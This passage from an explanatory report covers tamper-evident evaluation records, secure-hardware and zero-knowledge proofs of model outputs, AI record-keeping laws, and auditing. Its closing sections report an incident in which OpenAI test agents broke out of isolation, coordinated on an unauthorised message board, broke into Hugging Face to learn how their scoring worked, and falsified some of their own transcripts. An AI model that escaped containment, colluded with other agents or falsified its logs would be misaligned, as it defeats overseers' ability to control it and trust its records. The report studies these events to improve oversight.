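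The prototype can collect events from several stages of a model's development and use. An add-on for a popular training library logs the settings and scores of each run, and another component sits in front of the deployed model and logs fingerprints of requests and answers.

The prototype does not include the proposed signatures or outside timestamping. It would catch a careless edit, or one by someone who can change only a few lines, but not one by a company that recalculates the chain. The log is also unencrypted, so a company that stores sensitive details in it would have to add encryption and access controls.

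They also suggest a way to link different organisations' logs. A contractor could publish a signed pointer to an entry in its own log, with a few harmless details such as the model version. The company's auditor could then check the link without seeing the contractor's test questions.

### Running the test in secure hardware

A lodged fingerprint shows that nobody changed the score after logging it, but not that the model ever got that score. One way to prove that the model did is to run the test on a chip that isolates the program from the rest of the computer and encrypts its memory. The chip signs a statement of exactly which software it loaded, using a key the computer's owner can't extract.

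Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions and test program. The program runs the test inside the secure area and releases one overall result. The hardware then signs a statement that links this result to fingerprints of the model, the questions and the program, and the statement goes into a public log. People who later use the model in the same kind of hardware can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the audit.

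The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's secure servers. The servers had no graphics processor (GPU) and limited memory, so the researchers compressed the model by storing its numbers in 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU:

| | Secure hardware, compressed model | GPU, uncompressed model |
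| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |

The secure run cost about 48 times as much per token as a GPU run. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a GPU, and using the secure area roughly doubles the price again. The extra cost hardly matters for a short test. If the invented company's model wrote 500 tokens for each of 100 questions, the test would take seven and a half hours and cost $2.90. An agent test with 10 million tokens would take about two months on the same machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect the extra cost to fall to as little as five times on GPUs with secure features.

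The difference in accuracy is more worrying. With a cut-off of 55%, the compressed model would have scored below it and the full model above it. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally capable. Releasing only an overall result protects the questions but makes scoring errors harder to correct. If the company later found eleven faulty questions, as in the earlier example, nobody could rescore the test without running it again, unless the secure area had saved an encrypted log.

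Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which to trust. But the secrets would leak if any one system failed. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that such hardware usually offers limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It also isn't yet practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

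### Proving a result with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust a chip maker. It is data showing that a stated calculation gave a stated result, without revealing the secret inputs, which for an AI model are the weights. The developer publishes the test questions, the model's answers, the proofs and a fingerprint of the weights. Anyone can then check that a model with that fingerprint gave those answers.

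*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this for many types of model. A zkSNARK is a compact kind of zero-knowledge proof. Proving time grew quickly with model size. A small image classifier with about 20,000 parameters took 3 seconds per proof, while a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and needed a 219-gigabyte setup file. A language model also needs a separate proof for each token it writes, so a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with one-token answers would have taken 77 hours for that tiny model, although several machines could have shared the work. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

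To manage this burden, South and colleagues suggested that the developer could publish the answers at once and the proofs later, or prove only the answers that someone challenges. Suppose a company secretly used another model for 5% of its answers. A checker who picked 59 answers at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of picking at least one from that model, and the company could not give a valid proof for it.

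The technique was too slow for large models until recently. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge methods for language models as thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

### FlashProve and Anthropic's internal checks

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users can't tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted another model, or whether an attacker has tampered with the output. Outside evaluators have a similar problem, because the model they tested may not be the one a company serves to its customers.

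The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

| Step | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Committing to the weights, once per model | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Proving answers on one H100, a high-end GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
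| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof on an ordinary processor | About 17 seconds |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | 72 times across runs, 94 times at the heaviest load |

*Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve proves a request of about that length in roughly a minute, and it is faster per token when it proves many requests together. Part of the gain comes from Maverick using only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, because FlashProve's work depends on that number rather than the total.

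If each of the invented company's 100 questions and answers filled the 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove the whole test in about 16 minutes. The proofs would take up 1.9 gigabytes, and the reviewer could check them in about half an hour. However, proving even 1% of customer traffic would raise a provider's GPU use by roughly 70–90%.

The proofs could also show that the model wrote its answers after the company sealed its cut-off. This would require an outsider to send the company a random number after the sealing, for the company to include in every prompt. The company could still have done a practice run before sealing the cut-off.

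Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that FlashProve has a cap of 1,024 tokens per request, which is enough for many multiple-choice questions but too short for most agent tests. The figures also come from a version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, so a company that serves a more precise version would need proofs for that version. A proof that the model wrote an answer also doesn't show that the grader marked it correctly.

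The proof software, which Claude helped build, could also contain errors. The team checked the software's main security guarantees in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs might not match, and that people have to compare them by hand. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress".

Anthropic is also working on its own production systems. The 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes a separate prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks zero-knowledge proofs are only one of several ways to get enough assurance. This approach seems sensible for catching a rogue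 employee or an intruder, but signatures are less useful to an outside reviewer if Anthropic holds the keys.

Some checks need less computation but give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe one in which the provider records the steps of a model's calculation in a Merkle tree, then reveals only the parts a checker picks at random. They tested it on Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The method relies on clearly different models leaving different traces, so it may be worse at catching a slightly altered model than a complete substitute.

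A trusted outsider with access to the weights could also rerun a sample of the logged questions and compare the answers. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* explains that GPUs can give slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order, so the checker has to distinguish these differences from cheating.

### False entries, missing entries and bad tests

If an evaluator enters 54 when the score was 64, a hash chain will preserve the false number. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs reduce how many numbers people have to enter by hand, but someone still has to write the reasons for the approval and the statement that no runs were discarded.

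An event that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. The company could run five versions of its test in secure hardware, get a valid signed result for each, and publish only the lowest. The test software could partly fix this by logging a numbered entry before each run starts and immediately storing the entry's fingerprint outside the company. An abandoned run would then appear as a start without a finish. This only covers machines with the logging software, so an engineer could avoid it by copying the model to another machine.

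Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour. Outsiders would still have to trust that the records were complete. The AViD participants discussed sensors that measure a data centre's power use. These might reveal a large training run that a company had left out of its log, but a test of 100 questions would almost certainly use too little power to detect.

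None of these methods can improve a badly chosen test. South and colleagues write that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Even with a sealed cut-off and a proof of every answer, a quiz on the names of viruses would give the reviewer almost no evidence of whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen.

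## What laws and standards require to be kept

A tamper-evident log protects only the records a company puts in it. Several laws now specify some of the records companies must keep. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, sets separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, and for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act cover the largest developers. New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use hiring software. Two voluntary standards, the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, also call for documentation.

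| Regime | Who records what | Kept for | Who may demand it | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Provider: technical file with tests; logs of use | File 10 years; logs at least 6 months | National authorities; for some systems, the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, general-purpose models | Provider: model documentation with evaluation results | 10 years under the voluntary code | AI Office, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
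| California | Large developer: safety framework; summary of risk assessments | Redacted material 5 years | No routine right to the full file; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York State (from January 2027) | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (in stages, 2027 and 2028) | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Audit report for the model's deployment plus 5 years; redacted material 5 years | Auditor sees unredacted files; state gets a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
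| New York City, hiring tools | Employer: summary of a bias audit; notice to applicants | Until 6 months after last use | Anyone can read it; a city department enforces | $500, then $1,500 per violation |
| NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts them | The organisation decides | For ISO, the certifying body | None; for ISO, loss of the certificate |

No regime in the table expressly requires a record of the evaluator's dissent or of how long the approver had to read the results, both of which appear in the invented decision record. Only the EU's rules clearly cover the tests themselves, while the American laws mostly require policies and summaries.

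### High-risk systems in the EU

Suppose the invented company uses its own model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. Before selling it in the EU, the company must write technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restates this duty in Article 11. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and contain at least the items in the Act's Annex IV.

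The documentation that Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires is close to what a reviewer needs. It includes the test procedures, data and metrics, along with test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible, so the reviewer would know when each test took place and whom to ask about it. Smaller companies may supply the same items on a simplified form.

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the company to keep this file available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The period starts when sales begin, not when the system is withdrawn, so if an employer is still using the same version after 12 years, the company could already have thrown the file away.

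Logs of the system in use have to be kept for a much shorter time. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system works. For systems that identify people remotely, by their faces for example, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the article doesn't specify the details. Logs must be kept for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of the Act.

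If the tool rejects an applicant in January and she complains in September, the company may have already deleted the log of her case under the six-month minimum, and her complaint could fail as a result. The company would still have the signed test reports from before the launch. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, and an authority could argue that six months is too short for hiring. But these logs often contain personal data, which is a reason not to keep them for ten years.

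The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Under the 2026 regulation, it also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and courts. The hiring tool would qualify. The office can order the company to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance, if the company has not already deleted them. Its inspectors can copy records, seal premises, and ask staff for explanations and record the answers. If a company ignores a formal demand for information, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with annual revenue of €10 billion, that is about €1.4 million a day.

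A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists a separate tier, €7.5 million or 1%, for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company whose records reveal a breach might therefore face a smaller maximum fine for lying about the records than for the breach itself, though an authority that discovered the lie could presumably punish both.

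None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale before these dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. For example, if the company starts selling its hiring tool in November 2027 and never makes such a change, it doesn't have to write the file. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

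### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025, *Article 53* of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document a model's training and testing and the results of its evaluation, keep the documentation up to date, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including results, criteria, metrics and how the developer identified the tests' limitations. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. The invented company's score of 54 clearly belongs in this description, as does its cut-off of 60, which is an evaluation criterion. The annex doesn't require a record of who approved the release. It also doesn't mention discarded runs, although an honest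 description of an evaluation strategy ought to include them.

Article 53 sets no retention period for the developer. The Act does require a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the rest. Signatories keep their documentation for ten years. For each model with systemic risk, they also write a "Safety and Security Model Report", which goes to the AI Office before release. (This is a confidential report to a regulator, unlike the public model reports discussed so far.) It must include:

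- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders had a say
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation

Of the texts considered here, this one comes closest to the decision record described earlier. The company would have to explain why a margin of six points was enough and why it relied on a test of an earlier snapshot. The random samples let the office read some of the answers, but five out of 100 would often miss a fault that affects only some questions. If eleven of the 100 questions contained hints, as in the earlier example, the sample would miss all of them about 55% of the time, though the office can ask for more samples.

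Signatories also have to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they don't have to collect these records in one place until the office asks. A company could therefore comply by keeping notes in several systems and compiling an account of its decisions only when asked.

According to recital 41 of the 2026 regulation, the Code has limited legal effect and does not grant a presumption of conformity with the Act. Martino Lena, however, writes that signing it does create such a presumption. Developers may still rely on the Code to show that they meet their duties. A signatory that follows it has a good argument that it complies, but the Commission may disagree. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, have to show compliance in some other way.

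### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

For the first year that the duties for general-purpose models applied, the Commission could not enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, its main powers have been to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission may request not only the prescribed file but also any additional information it needs to assess compliance. That could include run logs or the minutes of the meeting that approved a release. Unlike the new rules for AI systems, Articles 91 to 93 don't spell out a power to order a model developer to preserve such material in advance, so the developer may no longer have a log when the Commission asks for it.

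The European Commission's second power helps when the records are poor. According to its summary of *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A new test can show what the model can do now, but not what the company knew when it released the model.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

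The first cases may come soon. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The two companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

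Some lawyers think the EU AI Act does not cover tests of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. Article 2(8) more broadly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On this reading, if an unreleased model breaks out of its test, the company does not have to give the Commission any documents about it.

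There are good arguments against reading the exemption so broadly. Article 55 tells developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Article 2(8) excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. Its drafters probably had planned trials in mind rather than an accidental escape, but an agent that attacks a real company's servers is acting outside the laboratory. The exemption also ends at release, so it does not cover tests of models already on the market.

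The dispute matters most for the records of models that never reach the market. Once a company releases a model, Annex XI requires it to describe its evaluations, including those it ran before release. If it cancels the model after an alarming test, there may be no file that anyone can demand, even though a regulator could learn more from that test than from most tests that models pass.

### California, New York and Illinois

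California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The New York and Illinois laws follow the same model, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds all three very similar except for the audits in Illinois.

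The main duties in the state laws apply to developers with annual revenue over $500 million that train a "frontier" model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards this total. The threshold is ten times the EU's. Because it measures computing power rather than ability, the state laws could stop covering a model if its developer found a way to train an equally capable one with a tenth of the computing power.

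A large developer has to publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before final passage, requires summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. An ordinary model report can contain all this. The invented company could probably comply by writing that it had tested its model's knowledge of virology and found it below the threshold for concern. It wouldn't have to publish the 54, the 60 or the error bars, or keep the run log.

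Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Illinois text doesn't specify when the five years begin. If they begin at publication and a company offers the model for six years, it could discard the unredacted report while customers are still using the model.

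The original version of New York's RAISE Act contained a much stronger rule, which was not enacted. It would have required developers to record the specific tests they used and the results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing, according to summaries such as one on JD Supra. Developers would have had to keep these records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the same retention period for the unredacted safety protocol. With such records, the reviewer could have repeated the invented company's test if the model still existed.

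Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She thought it imposed broad duties on developers without being specific enough. She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the amendments replaced much of the act with text from California's law but preserved some of New York's own provisions. The amended act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but appears to drop the duty to keep replicable test records, which California's law does not contain.

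It could return through rulemaking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad authority to make rules. Financial regulators are used to asking companies for their working papers, but it is not yet clear whether the department may demand test records from AI developers, or whether it will.

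Illinois went further than the others by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its duties, including following its own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer published, plus any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may restrict how the auditor handles this material, for example by requiring it to be read on the premises or by limiting notes.

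The audit report must describe the methods used, the information reviewed and any material departures from the rules, and the lead auditor must sign it. The company must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. A state official who asks for the report is entitled only to a redacted copy. The auditor may be the only outsider who compares the public summary with the records behind it, unless the attorney general obtains more in a lawsuit.

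The Illinois act allows fines for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, skipping the audit or breaking one's own framework, among other violations, but it doesn't list failing to retain a document. A developer could therefore be fined for deleting test records that its framework promised to keep for ten years, but probably not if it had made no such promise.

The maximum state fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's $1 million maximum is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million. State fines can add up over several violations, and an accusation from an attorney general may hurt a company's reputation more than its finances. But a company that considers only the money could still choose to publish nothing awkward and accept the risk.

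Congress has not passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals as of early December. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but it sets no binding safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

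### What the voluntary standards ask for

In its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, NIST asks organisations to document how much risk they will tolerate, the test sets, metrics and tools they used, and the risks that remain after precautions. It also asks them to record which risks they will not or cannot measure, a useful entry that laws tend to omit. In the invented case, the entry might read "we did not test whether further training would raise the score".

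Someone must then decide whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST deliberately doesn't say how much risk is too much, so an organisation could follow the framework carefully and still accept a risk that most people would refuse.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI across an organisation, requires criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and records of risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews. It also lists 38 controls, which cover test criteria, technical documentation and event logs, among other things. An organisation may leave out some controls but must justify each omission in writing. The organisation decides how long to keep most records.

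An outside body can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers the management system, so it shows that the invented company has a procedure for choosing cut-off scores, and probably that the company follows it. It doesn't show that 60 was a sensible choice for this test.

No regulator fines anyone just for ignoring either standard, but a promise to follow one can become binding. The Illinois act requires a developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards, and a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. If the invented company's framework says "we document our tests as ISO/IEC 42001 requires", the company could be fined up to $1 million for failing to do so. Customers can also write a standard into a contract. In both cases the obligation depends on the wording, and a company that writes "we take account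 of ISO/IEC 42001" has promised very little.

### Which thresholds need a justification

Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's rules for high-risk systems clearly require a company to set thresholds before testing. Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to the system's purpose. Because the technical documentation has to demonstrate compliance, it should show that the company set the threshold before the test and explain why it was suitable. The invented company couldn't lawfully set its hiring tool's pass mark after seeing the score. This requirement doesn't cover tests of whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon.

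For those models, Annex XI requires documentation of the evaluation criteria but not the reasons for them, although it does require the rationale for key choices in designing and training the model. The Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to justify how they decide that a risk is acceptable. Martino Lena objects that it leaves signatories to judge what counts as an adequate justification. The AI Office can press for a better justification, but without an agreed standard it may find it hard to treat a weak one as a breach.

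The American state laws require a developer only to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish a justification within 30 days. The laws set no standard for the justification, so a single line, like the one Anthropic gave for changing its weapons threshold in May, might be enough.

Requiring companies to justify changes to a threshold, but not the original threshold, creates a poor incentive. A company that starts with a lenient threshold never has to defend it, while one that starts with a strict threshold must publicly explain any later change, even one that makes it stricter. The rule also covers only what is in the framework. The invented company's framework describes the capability threshold only in words, and the cut-off score is in an internal test plan, so the company could raise the cut-off from 50 to 60 without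 publishing anything.

The Illinois audits may not catch a weak threshold either. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could therefore approve the invented company's release without asking whether 60 was a safe cut-off.

### A disclosure law in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a duty to publish test results can fail. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must notify applicants, have the tool tested for bias every year by an independent auditor, and publish a summary of the results.

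The main number in the summary is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. US regulators have long used the rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish 0.7 and continue to use the tool, although it might risk a discrimination lawsuit.

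In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

Those figures don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them.

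The city did little to check whether employers complied. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers comply. Staff also misdirected 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline.

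The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Both had much the same public information, so most of the difference probably came from how thoroughly they looked and how well they understood the tools.

The fines were a weak deterrent because they matter only if someone notices the violation. The first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and each later one carries a fine of $500 to $1,500. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could in theory owe about $546,000.

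The largest AI developers are less likely to stay silent, because there are only a few of them and they can't easily deny having $500 million in revenue or having trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. But the state laws leave other questions to the developer. For example, a company has to publish a new report if it substantially modifies a model, and the Illinois act lets the company describe in its own framework how it determines whether a modification is substantial. If the invented company updates its model in June and publishes nothing, an outsider again won't be able to tell whether it had nothing to report or broke the law.

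## How reviewers and investigators use the records

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets rules for the financial auditors of US listed companies. Under its standard *AS 1215*, the records of an audit are good enough only if an experienced auditor with no previous connection to it can understand from them what the team did, when and how thoroughly, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and on what date.

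The reviewer of the invented company's release is that kind of stranger. The test is whether she can follow the work, so it reveals gaps that a count of completed fields would miss. If the company gave "expert judgement" as its reason for the cut-off of 60, the field would be filled in, but she couldn't tell which experts the company had consulted or what they had thought. The PCAOB also doesn't accept a completed and initialled checklist without supporting working papers.

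The board also limits how long auditors may take to assemble the final file. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the board has cut the maximum from 45 days to 14. With a shorter deadline, auditors have less time to revise the file to make their work look better, and the people who did the work still remember it.

An AI company could run the test with little effort before each release. It could give the file to an experienced evaluator from another team, ask her to write one page on what the company tested and why it approved the release, and compare that page with the approver's own account. Any difference would point to something missing from the file.

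### A proposal for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of leading AI companies. The audits would cover whole companies, including how they use models internally and make safety decisions. Most outside assessments today rely on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

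The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. An auditor who receives one run log, for example, may have to take the company's word that there were no other runs. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend level 2, which gives auditors more access and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

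Two of their recommendations would change what the files contain. An audit finding should list the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them fails, much like the "Approval lapses if" row in the invented decision record. Auditors should also make their own procedures traceable, and a body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. The experienced-auditor test would then apply to the auditor's records as well as the company's.

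AI audits are only partly comparable to financial audits. A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed, settled rules, and many experienced auditors could take over the file. AI has few agreed criteria and few people with the necessary experience. Brundage and colleagues count raising standards and training more auditors among the most urgent problems.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face break-in

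In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found.

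The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. The answers came mainly from two sets of records:

| Record | What it helped to settle | What was missing |
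| --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of a message board the agents had set up without permission, with about 1.2 million entries | How the agents shared ideas and divided up work, in more than 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent through other channels |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | Why agents joined in, and whether they tried to hide it | Exact times of individual actions, and small parts of most transcripts |

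The investigators learned most by linking each message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. The message showed what the agent had told the others, and the transcript showed its reasoning at the time. From this they concluded that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers. A record of the break-in from Hugging Face's side could hardly have shown this aim.

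METR needed several attempts to get the right transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way is useful for studying the attack, but it would tend to omit agents that used the board without joining the attack. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the board, some of which were also in the first set.

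On the third visit, the investigators also learned that they had misread "PHASEONE", a word that appeared in many messages. They had thought it meant a stage in a project, but it was part of the name of an agent that had coordinated much of the work. Even an experienced reader with thousands of messages can misunderstand them if nobody who knows the system explains the terms.

The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, and OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct when individual actions happened. METR developed a method for estimating these times and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. The estimates are probably good enough to show which day a project began, but settling a dispute over which of two agents acted first might require better evidence.

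To estimate how complete the records were, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of that activity. An estimate from 100 messages could be off by five or six percentage points, but it is still far more useful than a promise that the records are complete. Any reviewer with two linked sets of records can run the same check.

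### When the model may have edited the log

In this case, the models being tested had a reason to alter the records, whereas so far it has been an executive or an employee. The agents wrongly expected the scoring system to check their transcripts for how they had solved each task. Many looked for ways to alter the transcripts, and METR estimates that about 7% contained some false entries. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot.

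METR found no sign of larger or subtler changes to the message board but could not rule them out. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. According to an OpenAI presentation, agents had by 19 July gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the board in any way that mattered, since it saw no successful attempt and the agents had little reason to try.

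If OpenAI had given an outsider a fingerprint of the board on 13 July, METR could have checked whether anyone changed the existing entries over the following week. A company that tests capable agents should probably keep its logs, and any fingerprints of them, on systems the agents can't reach.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that METR did not notice for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. Grading models seem to give higher scores to answers from their own family, so a second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check.

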